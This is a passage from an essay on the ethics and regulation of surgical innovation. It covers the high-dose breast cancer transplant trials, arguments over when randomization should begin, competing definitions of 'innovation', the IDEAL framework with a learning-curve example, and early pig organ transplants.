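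Insurers often refused to pay because they considered the treatment experimental. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, who had died after her insurer, Health Net, refused to cover a transplant. The next year the federal government required its employees' health plans to cover the procedure. More than 30,000 women had received it by the time trials showed that it did not work, according to *False Hope*, a 2007 history by Richard Rettig and colleagues. Two of the main American trials together randomized fewer than 1,000 women, and each took about seven years to recruit its patients. Women who could get the transplant outside a trial had little reason to join one and accept a 50% chance of not getting it.

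Four of the five randomized trials presented at a cancer conference in May 1999 found no survival benefit. The fifth was by Werner Bezwoda in Johannesburg, who admitted to misconduct after American auditors visited him in early 2000. That year Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues published their trial in women with metastatic cancer, in which 32 percent of the transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38 percent of the women on conventional doses. Peters's own randomized trial, published in 2005, enrolled 785 women with cancer in ten or more lymph nodes. After five years, 61 percent of the high-dose group were free of relapse, compared with 58 percent of women who had the same drugs at lower doses without a transplant. The high-dose treatment killed 33 women, and the lower doses killed none. In 2011 Donald Berry and colleagues pooled 15 trials in women whose cancer had not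 spread to distant organs and found that the treatment delayed relapse somewhat without significantly improving survival.

This case is good evidence that a treatment can spread before it has had a fair test, and that its availability can then slow the test. Doctors did study the treatment, however. Peters's first series was a planned study, so it would count as formal research in the Belmont Report's sense, and the large randomized trials began around 1990, before most of the women had their transplants. But the early research lacked a fair comparison. A protocol without a control group did not prevent the mistake, so the case supports a stronger rule than the one the commissioners wrote.

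A trial can still be possible after a procedure becomes popular. Surgeons in the United States were performing about 650,000 arthroscopic operations for knee arthritis each year when Bruce Moseley's team compared the operation with a sham. Hostiuc and colleagues report that 56 percent of the 324 eligible patients agreed to take part, although the team had told them they might get only skin incisions. The operation did no better than the sham, but surgeons were still performing it 14 years later.

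Doctors may thus ignore a late trial even when somebody manages to run one. Chalmers describes how doctors kept giving the hormone stilbestrol to hundreds of thousands of pregnant women a year to prevent miscarriage for at least ten years after five controlled trials had found it ineffective. They stopped only after researchers found vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters. It is better to have the evidence before doctors come to rely on a treatment, though even then they may not act on it.

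### The case against early trials

Many surgeons object that a new operation is still changing, so an early trial may show that a crude version fails when a later one would have worked. Results also depend on who operates. The brain surgeon Harvey Cushing lost 24.7 percent of his patients between 1896 and 1911, but only 8.8 percent by 1930–31. His contemporaries were losing roughly 35 to 45 percent in the late 1920s, according to figures that the physician and ethicist Joseph Fins takes from Cushing's biographer. A trial of brain tumour surgery in 1905 would have tested a worse operation than Cushing's later one, and a different operation again if his colleagues had performed it. Because an inventor's skill may decide whether an early trial succeeds, Fins (2008), in *Surgical Innovation and Ethical Dilemmas*, would not automatically exclude inventors who have a financial interest, provided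 they disclose it.

Fins also argues that surgeons relate to their work differently from doctors who prescribe drugs. Colleagues ask what happened when an internist's patient dies, but they ask what the surgeon did when a surgeon's patient dies. Fins calls this closeness between the surgeon's hands and the result "surgical proximity". A surgeon who feels so responsible usually won't operate unless she already believes that the benefits outweigh the risks. A randomized trial is supposed to start from equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. Fins says the surgeon lacks this uncertainty, even if the evidence justifies it. Desperate patients may also take her willingness to operate as a sign that the operation works.

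The most serious objection is that early study may keep a new procedure from a dying patient who has no other treatment. A protocol takes time to write and approve, and if the study is randomized, he may be assigned to the care that is already failing. Fins complains that the precautionary principle, the rule of avoiding actions whose risks are unknown, always favours the status quo, which for this patient is death.

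Finally, some important advances began in routine care, without a hypothesis in a protocol. In the 1980s the French neurosurgeon Alim Benabid was using electrodes to find which part of a Parkinson's patient's brain to destroy when he noticed that the tremor subsided. He wondered whether stimulation could replace destruction, which led to deep brain stimulation. Wilder Penfield used electrical stimulation to plan operations for epilepsy, and his observations over many patients became a map of how the brain represents the body.

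These examples are weaker evidence against requiring early study than they seem. Such a rule would not have stopped Benabid from noticing the tremor, because it would have applied only later, when surgeons began to offer stimulation as a treatment. The examples also leave out the failures of informal experiment, such as the mammary artery operation.

The surgeon's conviction complicates a trial but doesn't rule one out. In Dimond's trial, the surgeon knew which patients had had the real operation, but the cardiologists who judged the results did not. Equipoise can also exist among surgeons as a group when each is certain but they disagree with one another. The objections about changing technique and dying patients are harder to answer.

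### Randomize the first patient

Chalmers's answer to the first of these was to randomize from the start. He first proposed this in Chalmers (1968), in *When should randomisation begin?*, and repeated it in a 1977 letter urging his colleagues to "randomize the first patient", as Dickersin and Chalmers (2014), in *Thomas C Chalmers (1917-1995)*, recount. (He took his own advice. When he developed prostate cancer, he insisted on being treated within a randomized trial.)

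Chalmers's argument is about honesty with patients. A doctor who gives a new therapy in the hope of helping may harm the patient instead, as the many abandoned therapies show. It is therefore fairer to give each patient an equal chance of receiving the standard treatment, which may turn out to be better. Surgeons reply that the new operation isn't yet good enough for a fair comparison. Chalmers asks what they will tell the people they operate on. An honest surgeon would have to state on the consent form that he is avoiding a trial because the operation might compare badly with the usual treatment, and Chalmers thought that nobody who read this would volunteer.

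This is a strong reply where a decent standard treatment exists. Where none does, a patient could reasonably accept an operation he knows is imperfect, and Chalmers's consent form would not put him off. There is also a statistical problem, which Chalmers knew well. In 1978 he and his colleagues re-examined 71 trials that had reported no benefit, and found that only 14 were large enough to rule out a 25 percent improvement. We would learn very little from the first twenty patients of a new operation, split into two groups, unless the effect was enormous. If the surgeon's technique was still improving, we might also draw the wrong conclusion. Randomizing these patients makes sense as the start of a larger trial, provided nobody treats the early results as conclusive.

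### Is surgery an exception?

London argues against what he calls surgical exceptionalism, the view that operations differ so much from drugs that the usual rules of testing shouldn't apply. The strongest version holds that every operation is unique and therefore an innovation. A moderate version holds only that rules designed for drugs would damage surgery in practice, and a weak version limits this claim to areas where existing treatments are poor or absent.

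London replies that exceptionalists, who value the constant change in surgery because it produces progress, face a dilemma. If operations vary too much to compare, nobody can know that the changes are improvements. If surgeons can compare them well enough to learn from experience, others can compare them in a formal study. Both sides therefore agree that surgeons must evaluate new operations, and disagree only about the method. This argument refutes the strong version, but London accepts that the weak one still holds as a practical claim, because an operation may be comparable in principle and still be very hard to test while it is changing.

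London also rejects the idea that a surgeon escapes the duties of a researcher by not writing a protocol. Those duties exist because the wish to learn can conflict with the patient's interests, and this conflict is present with or without a protocol. He ranks approaches by how well they serve the patient and how much reliable knowledge they produce. Informal research tends to do badly on both measures, since the surgeon uses a treatment of unknown value and learns little from it. He concludes that another approach will almost always be at least as good on both and better on one.

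The conclusion is convincing for some alternatives. If a surgeon is going to perform twenty new operations anyway, she can decide in advance what to record and have somebody else assess the results, with little or no loss to her patients. The conclusion is less convincing for randomization, because a patient who would have had the new operation may be worse off if he is assigned the old one. London doesn't insist on randomization at every stage. He recommends databases that follow every patient, "tracker" trials that follow a procedure as it changes, and other designs suited to early development. He also exempts surgeons who have to improvise in an unforeseen emergency. But he thinks that the more uncertain a treatment is, the greater the surgeon's duty to find out whether it works.

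### Facts and values

Part of this dispute is about facts that evidence could settle for each procedure: how quickly results improve with practice, how long approval takes, how many patients die waiting, and whether people who get a new operation outside a trial do better or worse than those who get the standard treatment. The last question matters most to the dying patient, and defenders of informal innovation tend to assume the answer. In the breast cancer trials, the women assigned to conventional treatment survived at least as long as the others and avoided a more toxic treatment. Nobody could have known this without the comparison, and the next procedure might turn out differently.

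The rest of the dispute is about values. In an early study, the first patients accept limits on their treatment partly for the sake of later patients, and people disagree about how much a doctor may ask of them. They also disagree about whether a well-informed adult should be able to have an untested procedure outside a trial. A woman with advanced breast cancer in 1992, for example, could have understood that nobody knew whether the transplant worked and still have preferred it to a place in a trial. Chalmers wanted inadequately tested treatments used only within randomized trials until their effects were known, while Robertson gave more weight to the current patient. More survival data would not settle that disagreement. *Innovative surgery* likewise concludes that better evidence and regulation will resolve some of the ethical problems of new operations more easily than others.

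## How new is radically new?

The case for early study applies only to procedures that are new enough to need it, and the commissioners did not say how new that is. Surgeons and ethicists have since proposed several tests. Some are based on how far a procedure departs from what other surgeons do, some on the evidence for it, and one on what anybody knows about its risks. The tests also differ in who applies them, which matters at least as much as the criteria.

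### Departure from accepted practice

The Belmont Report treats a doctor's significant departure from standard or accepted practice as an innovation. Birchley, Ives and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualising Surgical Innovation*, found that later writers commonly repeat this formula. The doctor has to be the first to apply it, because nobody else knows yet what she plans to do.

London points out that "innovation" is a comparative word. A procedure is new only relative to some baseline, so the choice of baseline can decide whether it counts as radically new. A surgeon writing for Science-Based Medicine describes how another surgeon, Sid Schwab, developed a "mini-cholecystectomy", the removal of a gallbladder through a small incision, before keyhole surgery existed for it. Schwab made his incisions smaller over time, knowing that he could always enlarge one if he got into difficulty. He ended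 up using a headlight, special instruments and a different technique. Probably none of his changes was significant compared with the previous week's operation, but the result was a new procedure compared with what other surgeons were doing. The test can detect such gradual change only if somebody fixes the baseline in advance, for example as the operation the surgeon learned in training.

London adds that "innovation" is also a term of praise, because it suggests improvement. This makes it a poor word for a procedure whose value nobody knows. Some of the definitions that Birchley and colleagues collected imply that an innovation must succeed. These definitions would exclude failed operations, which reviewers most need to hear about.

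Other definitions list the kinds of change that count. In 2002 the ethicists Angelique Reitsma and Jonathan Moreno included novel procedures, significant modifications of standard ones, new uses for established techniques, and new combinations of a technique with another treatment. A surgeon can check her procedure against this list, but she still has to decide which modifications are "significant". Birchley and colleagues note that such words make a definition vaguer, but that leaving them out makes it cover too much.

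### Local practice, planning and risk

The Society of University Surgeons, an American association, published a position statement on innovation in 2008. According to Science-Based Medicine, its members wanted to write guidelines before the government did. The statement requires formal review if an innovation is planned and meets at least one of five conditions:

- the surgeon wants to confirm a hunch or theory about it;
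- it differs significantly from accepted local practice;
- nobody has described its outcomes before;
- it carries potential risks of complications;
- specific or additional consent from the patient seems appropriate.

The surgeon must then go to a local innovations committee, enter the procedure in a national registry and get additional consent. If she innovates without planning to, as may happen in an emergency, she tells the patient afterwards.

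An innovation has to meet only one of the five conditions, so the test is much less selective than it looks. Every operation meets the condition about potential risks of complications, because the statement does not require the risk to be higher than that of the usual operation. Read literally, the statement therefore requires committee review of every planned innovation, whether or not it meets the other four conditions. Whether a change is reviewed then depends on whether the surgeon considers it an innovation. Science-Based Medicine distinguishes innovation from "tinkering", a minor modification with no reasonable expectation of added risk, but says the line between them is somewhat arbitrary.

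The IDEAL framework, a staged scheme for evaluating surgical innovations, uses criteria similar to the Society's but requires all of them to be met instead of any one. It covers a new or modified procedure that differs from accepted local practice, has outcomes nobody has described, and may put the patient at risk. An operation that differs from a hospital's accepted practice, but whose outcomes surgeons elsewhere have already published, would meet the Society's test but not IDEAL's. Even so, Birchley and colleagues report that critics find IDEAL's definition too broad and hard to use.

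The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019) takes a different definition from the IDEAL literature: "new techniques, modified strategies, or innovative instruments". The definition is partly circular, since a reader must already know what makes an instrument innovative. The guide acknowledges that it is unclear when a variation becomes an innovation.

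### The Macquarie tool

Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia tried to replace the general question with specific ones that a surgeon or hospital could answer before an operation. They began with a definition, which the Royal College reprints. A procedure is innovative if it uses a technique or a device that is new in one of three ways:

- **altogether new**, as in the first face transplant or the first use of a laparoscope, the camera for keyhole surgery;
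- **new to an anatomical site**, as when a surgeon uses a laparoscope on an organ where nobody has used one before;
- **new to a patient group** whose results may be different, such as children.

Under this definition, an established operation that is new only to a hospital or a surgeon is not an innovation. The Royal College calls this "introduction".

The Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool, a checklist that goes with the definition, asks about introduction anyway. Its first two questions are whether this hospital and this surgeon have used all the planned techniques, instruments and devices before. The rest are whether surgeons routinely use them for this indication, and in patients of this sex, age and state of health. (It has no separate question about anatomical site, though a new organ would normally mean a new indication.)

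If the answer is "no," the hospital should still ask other questions. If the procedure is new to the hospital or surgeon, the hospital should ask about training, supervision and experience elsewhere. If the use or patient group is unusual, it should ask whether the surgeon knows the likely outcomes, whether other surgeons would want to read about them, and whether the team needs special preparation.

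So the tool is broader than the definition it comes with. This seems sensible, because a surgeon's early patients may do worse than her later ones even if the operation is thirty years old. Many British hospitals take the same view. In *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation* (2022), Cousins, Richards and colleagues collected policies on new procedures from 113 National Health Service (NHS) organizations in England and Wales. Of the 109 that described when a clinician needed local approval, 69 covered a procedure's first use in the organization and 67 its first use by the clinician. Only 28 mentioned uncertain outcomes.

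Few of the policies dealt separately with a procedure that nobody had performed anywhere, and those few differed on which committee should review it. Six sent it to the hospital's own committee and seven to a research ethics committee, the British counterpart of an IRB. Three policies covered a procedure new to the organization only if it was also a significant change in practice, and none of the three defined "significant".

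Birchley and colleagues make four criticisms of the Macquarie tool. It replaces the word "innovation" with "new", which is hardly clearer. Every new operation contains old parts, so newness is a matter of opinion and a surgeon can easily evade the tool. It raises many false alarms, which the surgeon must then identify. Surgeons also have conflicts of interest and may not be the right people to judge their own work. The Macquarie team has explored having the whole operating team complete the checklist, but Birchley and colleagues expect that junior members would find it hard to overrule the surgeon.

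The first criticism of the checklist is unfair. "Has this surgeon used this device before?" is much easier to answer than "Is this innovative?", and a nurse with access to the hospital's records could check the answer. The false alarms would be tolerable if the follow-up questions were quick to answer. The objection about self-judgment is more serious, and it applies to nearly all the other tests too.

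### Should a new technique count as research?

Mianna Lotz, one of the researchers behind the Macquarie definition, notes that surgeons often make important advances in technique on the spur of the moment. Research is usually understood to require planning, so these advances don't count as research, and the duties to monitor, report and publish don't apply. Lotz (2013), in *Surgical innovation as sui generis surgical research*, proposes to classify innovation in surgical technique as a distinct kind of research. Her stated aim is to improve the transfer of knowledge for the benefit of current and future patients. She discusses an online registry of results and cites aviation's anonymous incident reports as a model.

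Lotz directly contradicts the Belmont Report, which says that an innovation is not in itself research. Her proposal has the advantage that it covers surgeons who improvise, at least after the fact. She also counts failed attempts as innovations, which matters because a registry that collected only successes would repeat the main fault of the informal case series.

However, she doesn't say which changes qualify. She asks whether "new" means new to the world, the country, the institution or the surgeon, but leaves the answer to other work. Her proposal concerns technique, so a new implant put in by a familiar method seems to fall outside it.

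It is also unclear how much calling a procedure "research" adds. Lotz discusses Bortolotti and Heinrichs, who keep the word for activities aimed mainly at extending knowledge, but want ethical review of anything that puts patients at risk, whether or not it is research. A hospital could likewise require surgeons to report new techniques without calling them research, and then it would not have to explain why an unplanned operation counts as a study.

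### Untested rather than new

In September 1975, Robert Levine defined innovative therapy by its newness. He later argued that the feature of these treatments that calls for concern is their lack of validation, so "nonvalidated" was a better name than "innovative".

A reviewer would then ask whether existing studies are good enough to predict an operation's safety and effectiveness, rather than whether the operation departs from local custom. A colleague or regulator can look up those studies without knowing the surgeon's intentions or previous practice. The reviewer would also scrutinize common operations that nobody has tested.

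The test's breadth is also its main practical problem. The Royal College says that surgeons have often adopted new procedures without adequate evidence, so a reviewer who took Levine's test literally could have to examine a large part of ordinary surgery. Meyerson, in a 2013 definition that Birchley and colleagues quote, limits innovation to departures from standard practice "that are both nonvalidated and major". This definition covers a manageable number of operations, but it again relies on the undefined term "major" and excludes the old, untested operations that Levine's wording would have covered.

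Validation can also depend on the surgeon, as Levine recognized in 1975. There may be good evidence for an operation in general but very little about how well it works when a particular surgeon performs it.

### Dropping the word "innovation"

Birchley and colleagues looked for a working definition of surgical innovation but gave up. They gathered 220 sources and analysed 72. Writers disagreed about what drives innovation, where it happens, how it differs from normal practice, what it produces and who does it. Some treated it as a single event and others as a long process. Some thought the surgeon's intention to help one patient made an operation an innovation rather than research, while others thought surgeons couldn't reliably judge their own intentions.

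They concluded that people who evaluate or regulate surgery should stop using the term, a position they call eliminativism, and instead decide which feature of surgery needs attention and define that. Because their concerns are safety and transparency, they would look at how much anyone knows in advance about a procedure's safety and effectiveness. A reviewer would ask whether the procedure differs from existing ones in ways that substantially change the risks, how well experience with its tested components predicts those risks, and what might go wrong when surgeons combine the components for the first time. Surgeons would have to report any change, planned or not, that leaves the risks uncertain.

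This test handles some cases better than newness does. Manufacturers often sell slightly altered versions of each other's instruments, which may be new enough to patent without being riskier. But Birchley and colleagues also note that changing an instrument's colour could cause someone in the operating theatre to mistake it for another. If every uncertainty counts, the test covers nearly everything, so they need the word "substantially". Their complaint about the Macquarie tool then applies to their own test, since "substantially new" is no more precise than "radically new". Their test is still an improvement, because evidence about complications and untested parts can help show whether a risk is substantially new, whereas it's hard to say what evidence would show that an operation is radically new in general.

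### Four cases

The tests are easier to compare on examples. Suppose a surgeon plans each of the following:

1. She switches to another brand of suture, which is well tested and which her colleagues already use.
2. She takes a technique that is routine on one organ and uses it on another, where nobody has tried it.
3. She puts in an implant that researchers have tested only in animals.
4. She performs an operation that is routine at her hospital but that she has never done.

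The table shows whether each test would call for scrutiny, which could range from a conversation about training to a formal study.

| Test | Change of suture | Known operation, new organ | First-in-human implant | Familiar operation, new to the surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant departure (Belmont) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Society of University Surgeons | No, unless she considers it an innovation | Yes | Yes | No |
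| Macquarie definition | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Macquarie checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Innovation in technique as research (Lotz) | No | Yes | Only if the technique is also new | Left open |
| Nonvalidated (Levine) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uncertain risk (Birchley and colleagues) | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The clearest disagreement is over the last case. Most of the tests apply to the operation, which hasn't changed, although the patient's risk may have. Keyhole gallbladder removal shows why this matters. American surgeons adopted it widely before a complications registry showed that injuries to the common bile duct were 15 times as frequent as in open surgery, according to figures the Royal College cites. Science-Based Medicine says that the rate was considerably higher while surgeons were still learning and is now very low. The operation was already common when many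 of them first performed it, so a test of its novelty would hardly have applied to them.

Birchley and colleagues warn that treating every surgeon's first attempt at a procedure as an innovation would overload reviewers with low-risk cases. The Macquarie checklist handles this reasonably well, because its questions about a surgeon's first attempt concern training and supervision. A surgeon in that position probably needs an experienced colleague beside her more than a research protocol.

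For the new organ, every test implies that somebody should review the operation, but this doesn't tell us whether it is radically new in the commissioners' sense and so belongs in a formal study. Readers could disagree about whether it is a modest extension of a known technique or a new operation. The tests replace the question of how radical a change is with questions that are easier to answer, and a hospital would still have to decide which answers should lead to formal research.

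### What surgeons recognize as innovation

The table assumes that the person applying a test gets the answer right. In *Defining Innovation in Neurosurgery* (2018), Zaki, Cote and colleagues asked neurosurgeons to judge eleven invented cases. About 1,500 received the survey and 355 completed it, three-quarters of them in Europe. They said whether each case was an example of innovation, and whether the surgeon had violated ethical standards by not first getting approval from an IRB or innovation committee. The researchers counted 75 percent agreement as consensus.

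The neurosurgeons agreed that five cases were innovative:

- removing a tumour of the brain's lining with a laser;
- treating such a tumour with focused ultrasound;
- injecting a modified virus into the cavity left by a brain tumour;
- stimulating the brain to treat opioid addiction;
- leaving a light source in the brain to kill tumour cells.

In another case, a surgeon repaired the dura, the membrane around the brain, with a substitute never before used in a patient and supported only by animal data. At most a quarter of the neurosurgeons called this innovative, yet most thought the surgeon had acted unethically by not seeking approval first. They also did not reach a consensus that a balloon device used in a patient for the first time was an innovation.

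The dura substitute is essentially the first-in-human implant in the table. If a hospital required approval for "innovations" and let its surgeons decide what the word covered, they might not submit the implant, even though most of them would think it needed approval. They seem to use the word for treatments that are impressive rather than untested. The mismatch ran the other way for the virus treatment, which 90 percent called innovative but only 78 percent thought needed approval. The survey collected opinions about short descriptions and had a low response rate, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. It still supports Birchley and colleagues' view that the word is a bad guide to what needs review.

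In 2005 Reitsma and Moreno published a larger survey of American surgeons, with 665 responses to a 46-item questionnaire. They asked the surgeons to distinguish innovative surgery from research and ordinary practice, to judge hypothetical innovations, and to report their knowledge of the federal research rules. They also asked when a new operation needed specific consent or IRB review. The surgeons were fairly cautious about the hypothetical cases. Birchley and colleagues report that the surgeons regarded routine variation as a normal part of surgery, not as research. Reitsma and Moreno concluded that some innovations clearly fall under the federal research rules, while others may not meet the definition of research but could still need oversight.

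Surgeons may be less cautious about their own operations than about hypothetical ones. In an earlier pilot study, Reitsma and Moreno selected 59 articles describing innovative surgery, published between 1992 and 2000, and sent their authors an anonymous questionnaire. Twenty-one replied. Fourteen confirmed that their work was research, but only six had gone to an IRB beforehand, so at least eight had done what they called research without prior review. Only seven had mentioned on the consent form that the procedure was innovative, and only seven said they knew the federal definitions of research.

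The pilot study received 21 replies, too few to show how common this is. The authors may also have come to see their work as research only when they wrote it up. But if some surgeons skip review of work they recognize as research, a clearer definition will not be enough to change what they do.

### Who starts the review?

Review depends on someone recognizing that a procedure needs it, and usually only the surgeon can do so early enough. She may fail to because she believes in the operation, wants the credit for it, dislikes paperwork, or honestly thinks she is only slightly improving the usual procedure. Robertson's test of primary intent had the same weakness.

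The Royal College describes a breast surgeon who devised a "cleavage-sparing mastectomy" and performed it without peer review or strong oversight, harming many patients. Under almost any test in the table, a new and unevaluated cancer operation would have required scrutiny. A more precise definition would not have helped unless someone other than the surgeon had applied it.

A trigger based on risk avoids part of this difficulty. It doesn't depend on the surgeon's motives or on whether she thinks of herself as an innovator, and other people can check most of the relevant facts. A colleague can find out whether anyone has published results for the operation, and an anaesthetist can say whether a step is unfamiliar. But the trigger should be uncertainty rather than the surgeon's estimate of the danger. The first surgeons to take up keyhole gallbladder surgery might sincerely have estimated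 the risk as low, but there were no good comparative data on complications yet.

But somebody still has to apply a risk-based trigger. If the surgeon books the operation under its ordinary name, nobody will ask about its risks. Birchley and colleagues say that the test should not rely on individual surgeons' honesty, but they do not explain how a reviewer would learn of a change that the surgeon hasn't reported. Their proposal makes it easier to decide whether an operation needs review once someone has raised the question, but it does much less to ensure that someone raises it.

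No advance test can cover changes that a surgeon makes in the middle of an operation. Schwartz, whose proposal Birchley and colleagues mention, would require oversight for repeated uses of an innovation but not for a single use. This is reasonable because the surgeon may have had to improvise the first time, but she has usually had time to plan before doing the same thing to a second patient. Colleagues can also count operations more easily than they can judge her intentions, provided they recognize the second as a repeat of the first.

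An outsider is also more likely to notice a new implant than a new surgical technique. A hospital normally has to obtain the implant, which gives its staff a chance to ask about the evidence before a patient receives it. A new way of cutting or stitching may need no new equipment, so the hospital will usually learn of it only if the surgeon or someone else in the operating theatre reports it.

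## What does early formal study of a procedure look like?

The Belmont Report calls for formal research on radically new procedures but doesn't describe what that research should involve. Levine borrowed the phases of drug testing, which fit surgery badly. Surgeons had no agreed scheme of their own until a group of surgeons and research methodologists met at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009 and wrote the IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study). *No surgical innovation without evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) sets out the current version, which adds preclinical work and more advice on ethics.

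### From the laboratory to long-term follow-up

| Stage | Patients | Surgeons | Ethics review | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | None | Very few; often engineers or scientists instead | Rules for animal research, where relevant | The team has done every feasible study that could reveal a predictable risk to the first patient |
| 1. Idea | Fewer than ten, highly selected | One, or a small team | Local hospital and research rules, if the operation is planned | The operation is technically possible, seems safe and might work |
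| 2a. Development | A few tens | A few, usually at one hospital | Research ethics review | The surgeons have stopped deliberately changing the technique |
| 2b. Exploration | Often more than 100 | Many, at several hospitals | Research ethics review | Surgeons agree on the operation, the patients and the comparison, and will accept randomization |
| 3. Assessment | Many | Many, at several hospitals | Research ethics review and independent oversight | There is valid evidence of how the operation compares with current treatment |
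| 4. Long-term study | Everyone eligible | All who perform it | None as research, but patients' consent is needed for use of their data | Not applicable |

In the idea stage, the surgeon describes the technique in enough detail for an equally skilled surgeon to repeat it and reports every adverse event. BMJ's *Summary of IDEAL Framework and Recommendations 2019* (2023) adds that she should describe the patients she turned down during the same period and explain why. This makes it harder to pass off a few well-chosen patients as typical. Hirst and colleagues want surgeons to register every first-in-human procedure, including the failures. Because surgeons may fear lawsuits, the group suggests legal protection like that given to transport accident investigations.

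A surgeon who improvises in an emergency can only report the operation afterwards. If she has planned it, Hirst and colleagues expect her to follow local hospital and research ethics rules. This may add little at a hospital whose rules exempt innovative treatment from IRB review, though it sounds stricter than the Belmont Report.

The development stage covers the period when the operation is still changing. Surgeons write a protocol, then report every patient in order and record each change to the technique, with the reason for it. Hirst and colleagues give the example of a two-surgeon team that began removing the oesophagus with a robot. The team published the blood loss, operating time, length of stay and complications for each patient, and marked where in the series it had changed the technique. A Dutch team developing another way to remove the oesophagus filled in a form after each operation,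 according to *Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer*. The form divided the operation into four phases and had space for improvements to try next time.

In the exploration stage, more surgeons take up the operation and researchers find out which questions a randomized trial could usefully answer. Hirst and colleagues describe a study of women with fibroids at 20 hospitals, who chose between removal of the womb, removal of the fibroids and focused ultrasound. Complications and early recovery differed so much between the treatments that researchers could not honestly treat them as uncertain in a trial. Quality of life after six months was so similar that a trial would have needed a very large number of women to detect a difference. It was still unclear whether the fibroids came back, and a trial could answer that question.

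Chalmers wanted to randomize the first patient. Under IDEAL, surgeons keep careful records from the first patient but usually put off the main randomized comparison until the technique is stable. The delay answers the objection that an early trial would test a crude version of the operation. But it also gives surgeons time to become convinced that the operation works, and they may then refuse to randomize. Hirst and colleagues therefore want the trial to start soon after the technique is stable and before it is widely used. That period may be short, because many surgeons must have learned the operation but not yet decided whether it works.

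### Separating the learning curve from the operation

The learning curve is the improvement in results as a practitioner or team gains experience with a procedure. Early results can make a good new operation look bad, because the people performing it are still learning, while the surgeons performing the operation it would replace are already practised.

Suppose the standard operation causes a serious complication in 10 percent of patients. A surgeon starts performing a new one, and complications occur in her 2nd, 5th, 7th, 11th, 14th, 19th and 31st cases. She can follow her results on a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, one of the monitoring methods Hirst and colleagues suggest for the development stage. In a simple version, the line starts at zero, rises by 0.9 for each patient with a complication and drops by 0.1 for each patient without one. The line stays roughly level if her complication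 rate is 10 percent, climbs if the rate is higher and falls if the rate is lower.

| Cases | Complications | Expected at 10% | Height of the line after the last case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 11–20 | 3 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 21–30 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 31–40 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |

The line peaks at 4.1 after case 19. Her complication rate fell from 30 percent in the first 20 cases to 5 percent in the last 20, half the rate of the standard operation. The rate over all 40 cases is 17.5 percent, which makes the new operation look worse than the standard one. She could also have agreed in advance to stop for a review if the line crossed a set limit. With a limit of 3, she would have stopped after case 14.

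The chart doesn't prove that she improved. If her patients' risk had stayed the same, there would still have been about a 1 in 22 chance of at least six of the seven complications falling in the first 20 cases. One complication in 20 patients is also compatible with a true rate as high as 22 percent, using the same 95 percent bound as for the runs of survivors.

Even a real improvement could have other causes. She may have started choosing easier patients, or changed the technique around case 20. The records from the development stage help because they show whom she excluded and what she changed. A second surgeon who learns the final version provides a better test. If he also begins with a run of complications, the operation is probably hard to learn. If he does well from the start, the early version of the technique was probably the problem.

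In the exploration stage, researchers repeat this comparison with many surgeons. They can then decide how much experience a surgeon needs before joining the randomized trial, and how to analyse the results of surgeons who are still improving. Another option is an expertise-based trial, which randomly assigns each patient to a surgeon who performs only the operation he or she knows well.

These methods estimate how good the operation is once surgeons are experienced with it. A hospital deciding whether to offer it should also count the harm to patients treated while its surgeons are still learning. Hirst and colleagues recommend training and mentoring to reduce that harm. If an operation is only slightly better than the old one and takes 20 cases to learn, a surgeon who will see few suitable patients probably shouldn't adopt it.

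### How often surgeons follow the framework

Many more researchers cite IDEAL than use it. *Outcome selection, measurement and reporting for new surgical procedures and devices* found 1,207 records that cited IDEAL's main papers. Of these, 136 named IDEAL in the title or abstract, and only 48 of those 136 were relevant studies or protocols.

In *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*, Richards, Cousins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 48 studies that were reported as following IDEAL. Twelve of the reports did not mention ethics approval, and another five stated that it had not been needed or obtained. Six of these 17 studies were at the development stage, when IDEAL calls for research ethics review. Some teams may have had approval without reporting it, but these gaps appeared even among surgeons who had chosen to present their work as a model of good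 evaluation.

Changes were better reported. Olivier, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation*, reviewed 104 IDEAL studies, including some of the same ones, and found that 76 reported at least one modification. However, 47 didn't clearly report how many surgeons had operated, which readers need to know to interpret a learning curve. Only six of the 104 were randomized trials, which isn't necessarily a failure, since surgeons ought to abandon some operations before the trial stage and others may not have reached it yet.

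Surgeons who don't mention IDEAL probably do worse. Muskens, Diederen and colleagues (2017), in *Innovation in neurosurgery*, reviewed the literature on two innovations, removing tumours at the base of the skull through the nose and treating bulging arteries in the brain with a mesh device. None of the 24 clinical papers on the tumour operation reported ethics approval for a prospective study or the patients' consent to an innovative procedure, though several appeared before IDEAL did. Five clinical papers on the device fitted an IDEAL stage, and none compared the device with existing treatment, although doctors were already using it.

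In the review of weight-loss operations, *Navigating uncharted territory in surgical innovation*, the median time from the first operation on a patient to the first publication was five years, and in a quarter of the studies it was eight years or more. All six studies with confirmed registration appeared after 2009, but so did 46 of the others. The reviewers see no improvement since IDEAL, though their sample includes only five studies from before it, too few for a comparison.

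### Pig organs: from single patients to trials

Transplanting a pig's organ into a living person is radically new by almost any test, and in the United States it has moved into formal trials within a few years. Researchers first tried gene-edited pig kidneys in people who had died. In 2022 and 2023, the surgeon Bartley Griffith transplanted pig hearts into two living patients, using organs from United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. Both patients died within about two months.

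In March 2024 surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston gave a living patient a pig kidney for the first time. They used expanded access, which is FDA permission to use an unapproved product outside a trial. The kidney came from eGenesis, a company that edits its pigs to remove three sugars that provoke rejection, add seven human genes and disable viruses in their DNA. The kidney worked immediately. The patient's immune system began to reject it on day 8, but doctors reversed this with stronger drugs. He died suddenly on day 52. An autopsy found severe heart disease and no sign of rejection, according to Hindustan Times' *Pig kidney kept man off dialysis for 9 months*.

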